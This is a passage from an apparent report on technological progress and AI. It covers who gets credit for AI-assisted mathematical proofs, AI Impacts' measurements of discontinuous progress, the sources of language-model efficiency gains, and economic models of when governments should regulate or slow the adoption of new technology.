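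If either company had not done this work, the other's refutation would therefore still have appeared within days or weeks. But the refutation was not necessarily inevitable in 2026. Both models had presumably learned from much the same published mathematics, and their makers were competing to solve famous problems, so the two successes were not independent draws like the apples in Price's example. Human researchers had studied the hypothesis for more than 20 years without refuting it, so a refutation might have taken a long time if neither company had had such a model.

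Lance Fortnow, a computer scientist, noted in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Their speed is weak evidence of how soon they would have found a refutation themselves, because they already knew the hypothesis was false and had a complete proof to simplify.

In the other case, the people involved disagree about whether the work was independent. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. About 10,000 AI agents proved in 88 hours that speeds can become infinite under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster believes OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies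 having seen that work. It also says the prompts Buckmaster had typed into its coding tool over the preceding two months could not have influenced its model.

A researcher can benefit from a rival's proof without seeing it. Others who hear that a good mathematician is making progress with a certain method learn where to look, which may save them months of failed attempts. Such influence leaves little trace, and the people who received a hint may honestly not remember it.

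On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that speeds can become infinite with no outside force. Terence Tao discussed it in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (November 2026). Their result is stronger than OpenAI's, which needs an outside force. If OpenAI's publication did not help them, a solution would have come about ten weeks later without it.

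The delay without Buckmaster and Alpöge is much harder to estimate. According to OpenAI, there would have been no delay, because its agents would have found the same proof in September. If Buckmaster is right, OpenAI might not have tried that method, and the delay could have been much longer.

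## How often technology jumps, and where AI fits

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof appeared suddenly. People often assume that a sudden advance depended on an exceptional person, while a gradual one would have come from anyone. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has measured how common sudden advances are and investigated how the largest ones happened. Its findings make it possible to test that assumption.

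### Measuring a jump in years

The researchers call a sudden advance a discontinuity, and measure it by how many years early it arrived compared with the earlier trend. They explain the method with an example in AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. A technology scored 600 five years ago and had been improving by 2 points a year. A new version scores 800. The gain of 200 points equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, and it took five years, so the advance came 95 years early. For a trend that rises in a straight line, the size of the jump in years is

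*J* = (*x*₂ − *x*₁)/*r* − *t*,

where *x*₁ is the last value, *x*₂ the new one, *r* the earlier improvement per year and *t* the number of years between the two values. For a trend that grows by a steady percentage, the researchers extend an exponential curve instead.

They subtracted the years that passed, so a field that stands still for a century and then makes all the expected progress at once does not count as having jumped. They counted jumps of more than ten years' progress, and classed those of a century or more as large. They also judged whether the earlier trend was clear enough for the new value to be a real departure from it, because almost any line through a short or erratic series will miss the next point.

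AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated in 2020, covers 38 trends.

| Type of jump | Trends with at least one | Number of jumps |
|---|---|---|
| More than ten years | 20 | 88 |
| A century or more | 15 | 39 |
| A century or more, from a clear trend | 12 | 14 |

Ten events produced the 14 jumps in the last row, because one event can affect several trends. Grace gives the number of trends as 37 at the start of her 2020 summary but as 38 later, so 37 is probably an outdated count. On average, the large, clear jumps accounted for 14 per cent of a trend's total progress.

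The results depend on which growth curve the researchers extend. They found eleven jumps in the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships when they assumed linear or exponential growth, and none when they fitted a curve that accelerates towards infinity. With that curve, the *Great Eastern*'s lead over earlier ships shrinks from about 400 years to 11 or 13 years.

### A sample picked for its jumps

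AI Impacts looked for large jumps in technology where they seemed likely. The researchers collected about ninety suggestions, partly by offering a bounty and searching Google Images for abrupt-looking graphs, and then chose measures that had usable data. Of the 38 trends they studied, 12 (32 per cent) had a large, clear jump. The researchers treat this share as a loose upper limit for technology in general.

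The number of jumps also depends on what is measured. Features of products, such as the height of a building or the size of a ship, had 4.6 jumps per trend, against 0.7 for everything else. A rich enough client can order a very tall building whether or not it is good value. The three measures closest to overall value, which included the price of books, had no jumps, although the data for them were poor.

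Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who had separately investigated jumps in ship size, took a broader sample of 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors were presumably not looking for jumps. He judged that 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. Twelve of the jumps seemed big to him, which is 24 per cent of the sample. He guessed that a third of these, or four technologies (8 per cent), would pass AI Impacts' stricter test.

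Sempere's sample is fairer, but his measurements are weaker because he mostly read encyclopedia entries and used his own judgement. He admitted that someone interested in jumps may see too many of them. With only 50 cases, chance alone means that the 24 per cent could plausibly be anywhere from about 14 to 37 per cent. The share also depends on what counts as one technology, since a broad field such as robotics has more opportunities to jump than a single device. Probably about a tenth of technologies have a large, clear jump at some point, but the figure could easily be twice that.

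### Flying the Atlantic

Until 1919 the fastest way to cross the Atlantic was by ship. In 1909 the record average speed for a liner was about 26 knots (30 miles an hour). In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across nonstop in a modified bomber at an average of 106 knots. AI Impacts measures this jump as equal to 351 years of progress at the previous rate, which implies that the ship record had been rising by about 0.22 knots a year.

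Aeroplanes themselves had made no such jump. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, but only for hundreds of feet. Grace calculates that if it could have crossed the ocean at that speed, it would have been about six years ahead of the ships, too little to count as a jump. Over the next 16 years aeroplanes became faster and flew further, but their speed did not affect the crossing record until they could fly about 1,600 miles.

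The table shows a simplified version, in which an aeroplane's speed rises by 5 knots a year and its range grows tenfold every four years.

| Year | Aeroplane's range (miles) | Aeroplane's speed (knots) | Fastest ship (knots) | Fastest crossing (knots) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1903 | 0.16 | 26 | 25 | 25 |
| 1907 | 1.6 | 46 | 26 | 26 |
| 1911 | 16 | 66 | 26 | 26 |
| 1915 | 160 | 86 | 27 | 27 |
| 1919 | 1,600 | 106 | 28 | 106 |

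The aeroplane improves at the same rate throughout, yet the crossing record almost quadruples in the last row.

The jump also didn't depend on Alcock and Brown. The Daily Mail had offered a large prize for the first non-stop flight, and several crews were preparing to try for it. A few weeks before their flight, another crew had crossed in stages, taking more than ten days. If Alcock and Brown had crashed, somebody else would probably have made the flight within months, and the graph would look almost the same.

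Long-range missiles followed a similar course. A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so it needs a speed of roughly 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. The first one with enough range therefore had to be far faster than any aeroplane. The Soviet Union tested its R-7 in August 1957, a jump of about 500 years, and the United States first launched its Atlas missile the same year. Grace points out that someone who followed the steady improvement of rockets could have predicted the jump.

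### Nuclear weapons

Over about a thousand years, the best explosive went from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The nuclear weapons of 1945 were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT.

On an exponential trend, going from 0.5 to 2 in a thousand years means doubling every 500 years. Going from 2 to 4,500 takes about 11 doublings, or roughly 5,600 years. AI Impacts, using the detailed data, puts the jump at about 7,000 years. A linear trend through the same two early values would put it at about three million years, so the exact number means little for a jump this large.

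Nuclear weapons relied on fission, which physicists had only recently discovered and which releases far more energy than a chemical explosive of the same mass. Improving chemical explosives could never have made them nuclear. Transatlantic flight, by contrast, came from an existing trend crossing a threshold. Grace adds that by the time anyone understood that a nuclear weapon was possible, it was already worth a huge effort to build one. The American government spent about $23 billion in 2018 prices on the Manhattan Project. Nuclear weapons also involved a threshold, because a chain reaction needs a critical mass of material.

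Here commitment clearly affected the date. Officials paid for enormous factories before anyone had exploded a bomb, and without that money the physics would have stayed in the laboratory for longer. But the weapon's power came from fission, so a later bomb built by another government would have produced much the same jump. The Soviet Union tested one in 1949, but its scientists had information stolen from the American project, so we can infer little from that date about how long a bomb would have taken without the Americans.

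AI Impacts found no clear improvement in cost-effectiveness when nuclear weapons replaced earlier explosives, although the evidence was weak. An advance can be thousands of years ahead of the previous trend on one measure and ordinary on another.

### What jumps reveal about people

The size of a jump depends on how much better the new method is than the old one, which may have nothing to do with who made the change. Cyrus Field may have brought the Atlantic telegraph forward by years, but a cable laid ten years later would have had nearly the same speed advantage over ships.

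High-temperature superconductors are a harder case. A superconductor carries electricity without resistance, but only when very cold. Physicists thought that 1950s theory ruled out superconduction above about 30 kelvin, or −243°C. From 1983, Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller concentrated on oxides, while their colleagues mostly studied metal alloys. In 1986 they found an oxide that worked at around 30 kelvin, a jump equal to 26 years of progress at the earlier rate, though the earlier trend was uneven. The following year other researchers found a related material that worked above 90 kelvin, a jump of 140 years. Bednorz and Müller took the bigger risk, but the larger jump came from researchers who already knew which kind of material to try.

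Important advances can also happen without a jump. Penicillin caused no sudden drop in American syphilis deaths, which were already falling quickly. The previous treatment worked about as well but was much more unpleasant to take. A researcher who looked only for jumps would miss penicillin and the people responsible for it.

Jumps are more useful as a warning that the rate of progress may change. Grace found a sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of these at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year, and then rose by 5.7 kelvin a year. She describes this pattern as a quick observation that needs checking.

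### Where AI's efficiency came from

AI Impacts examined two AI trends and found no jump of more than ten years in either. AlexNet, the 2012 program that made neural networks the leading method for recognising images, was only a few years ahead of the trend set by earlier entrants in the same contest, though that trend covered two years. Chess programs' ratings rose so smoothly from 1984 to 2018 that a four-year lead stands out.

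The evidence for language models is more detailed. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms reduced the computation needed to train a model to a given standard by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which algorithms were responsible in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They took a small modern model, replaced one technique at a time with an older version, and measured how much more computation the model then needed.

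Most techniques made little difference. A newer activation function, the formula that determines how strongly each artificial neuron responds, saved a factor of 1.17. A better way of encoding word order saved a factor of 1.44, and new schedules for adjusting the learning rate saved less than 1.05. Together, all the tested techniques saved less than a factor of ten.

The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the separate results for four techniques gave an expected saving of a factor of 3.43, but reversing all four at once made a difference of only a factor of 1.33. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would run worse there than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it, so the test would exaggerate the modern engine's contribution.

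Much of the missing progress came from two techniques that save more computation as models get larger. The more important was the Transformer, a network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. It replaced the LSTM, which processes text one piece at a time. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. OpenAI researchers proposed one balance in 2020, and in 2022 a DeepMind team showed that smaller models trained on more text did better.

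| Source of the saving | Factor at the largest 2023 scale | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72 per cent |
| Better balance of model size and text | 3.7 | 16 per cent |
| Techniques that help equally at every scale | 2.6 | 12 per cent |
| All combined | about 3,360 | 100 per cent |

Because the factors multiply, each share is a share of the logarithm of the total. The paper's detailed breakdown comes to a total of 3,360, although its abstract gives 6,930. The earlier estimate is 6.5 times as large as the 3,360 figure. Better data and many small, unmeasured improvements might each account for some of the difference.

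Suppose a new design halves the computation a small model needs, and this reduction factor doubles each time the training budget grows tenfold. After seven tenfold increases, the design cuts the computation needed by a factor of 256. Engineers who tested it only on small models would see a modest improvement. Someone who plotted the efficiency of each year's largest models would see it rise smoothly for years as budgets grew, and might mistake the effect of one discovery for a steady series of small ones.

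Gundlach and colleagues show this with real designs. The efficiency of the largest recent models rises by about 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at about twice that of ordinary Transformers. A smooth trend is therefore weak evidence for gradual accumulation.

The figure of 352 is uncertain because it extrapolates from small experiments to vastly larger models. In the simplified example, if the saving's growth rate were a quarter lower, the final factor would be about 76 instead of 256. Researchers have also spent far more effort tuning large Transformers than large LSTMs, so LSTMs might do better than this comparison suggests. But the overall conclusion would change only if the small-scale techniques were much more valuable than they appear.

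### The early bets on scale

If a design shows its full value only in large models, somebody has to pay for a large model to discover that value. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, Dario Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI reported that language models improved predictably as their size, training text and computation increased. Later that year OpenAI trained GPT-3 with 175 billion adjustable parameters, compared with 17 billion in the largest model Microsoft had announced in February.

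The people who approved that spending were change-makers by this report's definition. But they had better evidence than Field had for his cable, because they could extend a measured curve. Others, such as Microsoft, were also already building larger models. OpenAI's decision probably made such models arrive one to three years earlier, though nobody can check this directly.

The materials were ready too. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) says that before ChatGPT's release in 2022, factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and vast quantities of text were already digital. Once companies knew how to use these, they could expand quickly, much as aeroplanes took the crossing record as soon as they had the range. The supply of AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022.

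The case for indispensable people is stronger for the earlier decades, when most of the field had discarded neural networks and only a few researchers continued working on them. If they had given up, the methods might have arrived much later. But other small groups of AI researchers also persisted for decades, with approaches that never worked as well.

### The falling price of AI

The price of using AI has fallen quickly for several years. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That price fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

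Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* lists the yearly price falls the researchers used for comparison: a factor of 1.84 for DNA sequencing, 1.51 for computing, 1.16 for lithium-ion batteries and 1.05 for American household electricity. AI's speed also affects how to read AI Impacts' results. If a price is already falling 13-fold a year, a jump equal to ten years of progress at that rate would be a fall of more than 100 billion times, so a fast-moving technology can change enormously without registering a jump.

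The average hides differences between tests. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka, neredeyse tarihteki tüm teknolojilerden daha hızlı ucuzluyor* reports that the price fell steadily on some tests, but on others it stayed flat for a long time and then dropped suddenly. The method produces some of these steps, because the lowest price can change only when a company releases a new model or cuts its prices.

The price of a given score falls by 66 per cent a quarter at first and by 32 per cent a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a new level can briefly charge a premium before competitors catch up, though they haven't tested this explanation. If they are right, rivals usually match a new model quickly, which suggests no one laboratory stays necessary for long. But like the researchers who simplified the 3-SAT refutation, those rivals already know the goal can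 be reached.

By other measures, prices fall more slowly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of performance falls five- to tenfold each year. According to Fortune (2026), the average price American businesses paid per million tokens (the pieces of text that companies charge for) fell from a peak of $1.15 in March 2026 to 68 cents by September. That is a fall of about 41 per cent in half a year, or roughly threefold a year. Customers don't switch to the cheapest adequate model every time one appears. Prices can also fall without any improvement in the technology, because investors are covering a company's losses.

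### Whether breakthroughs exhaust a field

The recombination model described earlier assumes that each new idea adds to the stock of ideas that people can combine. In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) argue that a very successful idea can also shrink that stock by drawing researchers away from everything else. They studied 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025, a period that includes AlexNet, the Transformer and large language models.

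The Gini coefficient here measures how unevenly papers are spread across topics. It is 0 when every keyword is equally common and approaches 1 when a few keywords dominate. It was flat until 2017, the year the Transformer was introduced, and then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 within eight years. Researchers moved between broad areas of computer science 918,862 times, and about 54 per cent of those moves were into AI.

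Lu and colleagues tracked ideas by counting nouns in abstracts. A noun became an active idea once it appeared in at least ten papers in each of two consecutive years, and stopped being one after three years without meeting that standard. After each breakthrough, the number of active ideas rose towards a higher ceiling and then dropped below it. The drop was modest after AlexNet but severe after the Transformer. The number has also begun to bend downwards in the large language model period, but they consider that period too short for a firm conclusion.

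The narrowing of attention seems real, since it appears in citations as well as keywords. The claim that stronger breakthroughs exhaust themselves faster is much less secure. It rests on three cycles, one of them unfinished, though the researchers found a similar pattern in structural biology. Nouns are also a rough measure of ideas, because a field that agrees on its terms may use fewer words for the same number of ideas. A new noun counts only after two years of use, so the most recent ideas may be missing from the data.

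Even if the number of active ideas is declining, AI's results have not yet become less impressive. A field can make rapid progress with one method while neglecting the alternatives it will need when that method stops producing progress. If this is happening in AI, competition between laboratories will not necessarily prevent it, because they may all be trying to improve the same design.

### Which parts of AI's record look gradual

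Chips are the clearest case of gradual improvement. The computing power a dollar buys rose by about 49 per cent a year from 2023 to 2025, according to the research group Epoch AI. Each generation of chips improved on the one before, and no single year stands out.

The growth in computation looks just as smooth, but better chips explain only a small part of it. Epoch AI (2026) reports that the computation used to train the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while training costs have grown 3.5-fold. Higher spending therefore accounts for almost four-fifths of the growth on a logarithmic scale. A small number of companies chose to spend that money and could have chosen otherwise.

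Progress in algorithms looks the least gradual. One design change accounted for most of the measured gain up to 2023, though companies had to keep increasing their budgets to benefit from it fully. There is less evidence about progress since then. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved performance as much as a tenfold increase in training computation would. That would be another large step, but nobody has yet separated its effect from that of the smaller improvements made at the same time.

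## When to act and when to wait

Whether a technology improves in large steps or small ones, a government has to decide when to regulate it. If it acts early, it may impose a rule that turns out to be unnecessary, but if it waits, it may allow harm that the rule would have prevented. Economists began to analyse this kind of choice in the 1970s, in work on roads, dams and forests.

### What waiting is worth

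Ordinary cost-benefit analysis replaces each uncertain quantity with its average and approves a project if the expected benefits exceed the costs. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974) showed that this method approves too many irreversible projects. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests.

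Some invented figures show why. A road is worth £100 million if the government builds it now and £90 million if it builds next year. The forest in its path is equally likely to be worth £40 million or £140 million, an average of £90 million. Building now therefore gains £10 million on average. But if the government will learn the forest's value within a year, it can wait and build only if the value is low. It then has an even chance of gaining £50 million, an average gain of £25 million. Waiting is £15 million better on average, even though the road passes the ordinary test today.

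*What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) distinguishes two ways economists measure this advantage. Arrow and Fisher's "quasi-option value" compares waiting and learning with waiting without learning. Without new information, a road built next year would gain nothing on average (£90 million minus £90 million), so the quasi-option value is £25 million. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, who treated an investment opportunity like a financial option, instead compared waiting with the best choice available if the decision were now or never. Their option value is the £25 million from waiting minus the £10 million from building now, or £15 million, and this is what the government gains by waiting.

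Waiting has option value only if the information can arrive without the road being built and the road would be costly to undo. If nobody will learn anything about the forest in the coming year, waiting just makes the road less valuable. OECD's *Quasi-option value* likewise says that delay gains nothing if it cannot resolve our ignorance. If the government could cheaply restore the forest, it could build now and correct any mistake later.

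Few decisions are wholly reversible or irreversible. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, notes that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs in one direction. So it is more useful to ask how difficult or expensive a decision would be to undo than whether it could be undone at all.

### When delay is the irreversible step

Regulating and waiting often both cause irreversible losses. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, points out that a power company can't recover the money it spends on equipment to clean its smoke, which is a reason to wait for better evidence. But if the pollution stays in the environment for decades, waiting also causes damage that nobody can undo.

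In his example, a policy costs $2 billion and permanently ends emissions of 300,000 tons a year. Each ton in the environment does $20 of harm a year. In ten years the government will learn whether the harm from then on is $10 or $30 a ton each year, which are equally likely. The pollutant clears at 2 per cent a year, and the discount rate is 4 per cent. An ordinary analysis puts the policy's net benefit at $500 million, which favors adopting it now. The table shows how the answer changes when the government can also wait ten years and adopt the policy only if the harm is high.

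| Case | Gain from waiting ten years |
|---|---|
| Basic example | $87 million |
| The pollutant clears at 1 per cent a year | −$162 million |
| The government can recover 90 per cent of the policy's cost by repealing it | −$98 million |
| Future harm is $0 or $40 a ton | $506 million |

Waiting is slightly better in the basic example, but acting now is better if the pollution lasts longer or if the government could recover at least three-quarters of the policy's cost by repealing it.

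In the last row, greater uncertainty about the harm makes waiting more attractive, even though the average harm is still $20 a ton. If the harm turns out to be high, the government will have the policy after year ten whether it waited or not. Waiting changes what happens after that date only if the harm is low, because the government won't have paid for a policy it didn't need. Pindyck calls this a "good news principle".

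The principle holds only if the policy would work as well in ten years as it does today. This is true in Pindyck's model, where the government can still stop all future emissions. The principle does not apply to a danger that might get out of control during the delay.

### A rule that produces information

In these examples, the government learns equally fast whether or not it acts. But many rules produce information, for instance by requiring companies to report accidents.

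In a simple example, a rule costs 10 a period and prevents 60 per cent of some harm. The harm has a one-in-four chance of being severe, at 50 a period, and is otherwise mild, at 5. If the harm is severe, the rule prevents 30 of it, for a net gain of 20. If the harm is mild, the rule prevents 3, for a net loss of 7. The rule's expected value is therefore −0.25 a period (0.25 × 20 − 0.75 × 7), and a government that considered only this figure would reject it.

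Now suppose there are two periods. If the government waits, it has a 0.3 chance of learning the truth before the second period, and it will then adopt the rule only if it knows the harm is severe. Waiting is worth 0.3 × 0.25 × 20, or 1.5.

The government could instead adopt the rule now with a reporting requirement, which raises the chance of learning the truth to 0.6. The rule loses 0.25 on average in the first period. If repeal is free, the government keeps the rule only if it learns that the harm is severe, so the second period is worth 0.6 × 0.25 × 20, or 3. The total is 2.75, well above the value of waiting, even though the rule loses money on average in any single period.

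If repeal costs 4, a government that finds the harm is mild will still repeal the rule, because keeping it would cost 7. A government that learns nothing will keep the rule, because the expected loss of 0.25 is smaller than the cost of repeal. The total is then

−0.25 + 0.6 × (0.25 × 20 − 0.75 × 4) − 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.85,

and waiting is better. The two choices are equal when repeal costs about 2.6, roughly a quarter of what the rule costs in one period.

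The delay may also do harm. Suppose that having no rule in the first period creates a 50% chance that severe harm becomes impossible to prevent. The value of waiting then halves to 0.75, and adopting the rule is slightly better even if repeal costs 4. The table also includes two other options: the same rule without reports, and a reporting requirement alone, which costs 1 and which the government can drop for free.

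| First-period choice | Repeal is free | Repeal costs 4 | Repeal costs 4 and delay is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Rule with reporting | 2.75 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Rule without reporting | 1.25 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Reporting alone | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |

The rule is better than waiting only because of the information its reports provide. Without reporting, it is worse than waiting even if the government could repeal it with no difficulty. When the rule would be hard to repeal and delay is safe, the best choice is to require the reports now and leave the rest until later. When delay is dangerous, reports alone are a poor choice because they may reveal a severe harm too late for the government to prevent it.

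Two periods may also be too few. If the second stage lasts five periods and the government learns nothing more during it, waiting is worth 7.5 and the rule with reporting is worth 12.45, even with a repeal cost of 4. The government bears that cost only once but benefits from the information in every later period.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a technology while it is new but can't yet foresee its harms. By the time the harms are clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. For example, he noted that an early royal commission on the motor car thought the car's most serious problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads.

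He doubted that anyone could forecast well enough, so he advised people to choose technologies and policies whose faults would show up quickly and be easy to correct. In the two-period example, this means raising the chance of learning the truth and lowering the cost of repeal.

Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, adds a political reason why acting later is harder. As an industry grows, it gains money, employees and public sympathy, which it can use to block regulation. A government that waits until it knows which rule is best may by then lack the power to pass it. Callander cites the American cryptocurrency industry, which became the largest political contributor in the 2024 elections. In the two-period example, an even chance that the industry would block the rule reduces the value of waiting to 0.75, just as an even chance of unpreventable harm does.

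Callander supports his claim with an argument and an example, but doesn't measure how quickly a government loses power. He also expects the first companies in a market to lobby for standards that suit their own technology and keep out later rivals, so even an early rule may be one they helped to write. One of his remedies is to decide, before the industry is strong enough to influence the choice, which agency will have authority over AI.

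### Small steps, taken early

People can favour gradual change without favouring waiting. Two of its best-known defenders in politics recommended small steps, which can be taken early.

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that reformers should tackle the most urgent evils one at a time by changing single institutions, such as health insurance or the courts. He called this piecemeal social engineering. If a reform fails, it does limited damage and the government can adjust it. People can also compare the results with what the reformer expected. When a government tries to remake a whole society at once, nobody can tell which measure caused which result.

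The American political scientist Charles Lindblom reached a similar conclusion in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959) by looking at how officials work. They can't list every option and predict all its effects, so they compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one. Lindblom thought this was sensible because officials know something about how the present policy works and can soon correct a small mistake. People who disagree about their ultimate aims can also often agree on a small change. In a later article, he argued that a rapid series of small changes can transform a policy faster than an occasional large change.

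Both arguments require someone to start, but they can support different timing. Nobody learns from a small reform until someone tries it, so a gradualist can favour acting early, with something like the reporting requirement in the table. Someone who admires bold change-makers might favour waiting, because a minister who expects only one chance to pass a large law has good reason to want better evidence first.

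The political scientist Yehezkel Dror objected in 1964 that Lindblom's method works only if present policies are fairly satisfactory and neither the problem nor the available remedies are changing much. Otherwise, officials have little useful experience to draw on, and small changes to an inadequate policy may leave it inadequate. This objection is serious for a new technology and weakens the case for relying on small steps alone. But it doesn't support doing nothing, because waiting also leaves the inadequate policy in place.

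### A model of slow adoption

The discussion so far has treated waiting as leaving a technology unregulated. But if people can't undo the use of a technology, the option value of waiting is a reason to hold the technology back. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models this case mathematically.

Their economy has many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may eventually turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. The damage in each sector is proportional to the technology's power, and some sectors can't switch back. Nobody knows at first whether a disaster will come, but each year without one makes it less likely.

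In the main version, the damage in every sector is at least as large as what the new technology produces there. A sector should then adopt the new technology when

α*Q*ₙ − *Q*ₒ > μλη × [*Q*ₒ/(ρ − *g*ₒ) + (δ − α)*Q*ₙ/(ρ − *g*ₙ)].

- *Q*ₒ and *Q*ₙ are the quality of the old and new technologies, and *g*ₒ and *g*ₙ are their growth rates.
- α measures how well the new technology suits the sector, and δ how much damage it would do there.
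- μ is the current probability that a disaster will ever come, λ the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and η the probability that the sector could not switch back.
- ρ is the discount rate.

The left side is what the sector gains this year by using the new technology. The right side is the chance of a disaster this year that traps the sector, multiplied by everything it would then lose. As years pass without a disaster, μ falls and more sectors should adopt the technology, starting with those where it could do the least damage.

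Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20 per cent chance of a disaster, which, if it is coming, would arrive after 20 years on average. They assume that half of the sectors using the technology could not switch back, and that damage would range from one to five times a sector's output. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability of one falls to about 8 per cent, and after 40 years to about 3 per cent. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8 per cent.

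A better technology spreads more slowly because the damage it can do grows as it improves. At a discount rate of 4 per cent, permanent damage that starts at £1 a year has a present value of £71 if it grows by 2.6 per cent a year, and £500 if it grows by 3.8 per cent. Faster growth also makes future output more valuable relative to today's, so a short delay matters less.

These results are sensitive to the assumptions. With a discount rate of 5 per cent instead of 4, Acemoglu and Lensman's formula gives full adoption after about 36 years for the slower-growing technology and 32 for the faster one, so faster growth no longer delays it. Their *Online Appendix* (2024) also considers damage that stays constant as the technology improves. Faster growth then favours faster adoption, and adoption is much quicker for both technologies. They defend their original assumption by arguing that more capable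 AI would be more harmful if misused. This is plausible for disinformation and cyberattacks, though better AI may improve the defences too. The case for gradual adoption is much more secure than the figures of 40 and 60 years.

Private companies will adopt the technology too early if they bear only part of the damage. Sectors may also adopt it in the wrong order. AI-generated disinformation, for example, could be profitable for a social media platform and disastrous for democracy. A single tax on using the technology would delay every sector, but the sectors that would bear the least damage themselves would still adopt it first.

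Acemoglu and Lensman propose a "regulatory sandbox". Sectors where a new technology could do little harm may use it freely, while the others must wait until a fixed date. They prove that when companies ignore some of the damage, at least one such policy is better than no regulation. But the regulator has to know roughly which sectors are dangerous, and a ban that lasts too long gives up benefits that have become safe to enjoy.

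### Learning from use

This model assumes that people learn about the danger at the same speed no matter how few sectors use the technology. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) shows why this assumption is important. If people discover harms only by using AI, holding back its adoption also delays the discovery.

Suppose AI brings benefits of 10 a period but has a 26 per cent chance of being harmful, in which case it also does 40 of damage a period. On average it loses 0.4 a period. As in Gans's model, using it fully in the first period always reveals any harm before the second, while using it at half scale has a 50 per cent chance of revealing it. If no harm appears, people use AI fully in the second period. If harm appears, they stop using it if they can, and continue at the same scale if they can't.

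| Use in the first period | Total value if people can stop | Total value if they can't stop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Half scale | 3.3 | 1.35 |
| Full scale | 7 | −0.8 |

If people can stop using AI later, it is best to use it fully at once, even though they expect it to leave them worse off at first. If they can't stop, a limited start is better than full use or none.

Testing before release may be better still. If laboratory tests had an even chance of finding the harm, waiting for the results would be worth 3.5, far more than a limited start that nobody could reverse. Gans thinks such tests work best when a product, such as a drug, behaves much the same in the laboratory as in the world. They work less well when people change their behaviour in response to the product. A test might show that AI makes it harder to assess students, for example, but not how schools would eventually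 adapt.

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) model a regulator who first decides whether an AI system can go straight to the public or must be tested in a sandbox, then uses the test results to release or withdraw it. Taxes alone do not work as well in their model, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't observe what each one expects. Their sandbox produces information, unlike the one in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, which only determines which sectors adopt the technology first and doesn't speed up learning.

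## Past policies adopted before they were sound

Engineers mostly improve what people already use, so a government that subsidises, buys or restricts a new technology also influences which technologies improve later. How easily it can correct a flawed policy depends partly on what others have built around that policy.

### How an early lead becomes permanent

*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) models a choice between two new technologies, A and B, each of which improves as more people adopt it. People arrive one at a time in random order, and each picks a technology and keeps it. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B.

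Suppose that each group values its favourite 2 points more than the alternative, and that every earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 points to its value for everyone. Someone who prefers B will then choose A if

0.1 × (*a* − *b*) > 2,

where *a* and *b* are the numbers of people who have already adopted A and B. Once A leads by more than 20 adopters, both groups choose it. Its lead grows with each new adopter, and nobody chooses B again. Economists call this lock-in.

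Until one technology leads by 21 adopters, the lead behaves like a running count of heads minus tails in fair coin tosses. Reaching that lead takes 441 adopters on average. From an even start, each technology has a 50 per cent chance of winning, but a lead of 10 gives A a 74 per cent chance, even though A is no better than B. A government can therefore ensure that A wins by buying the first 21 units of it before any private buyer chooses.

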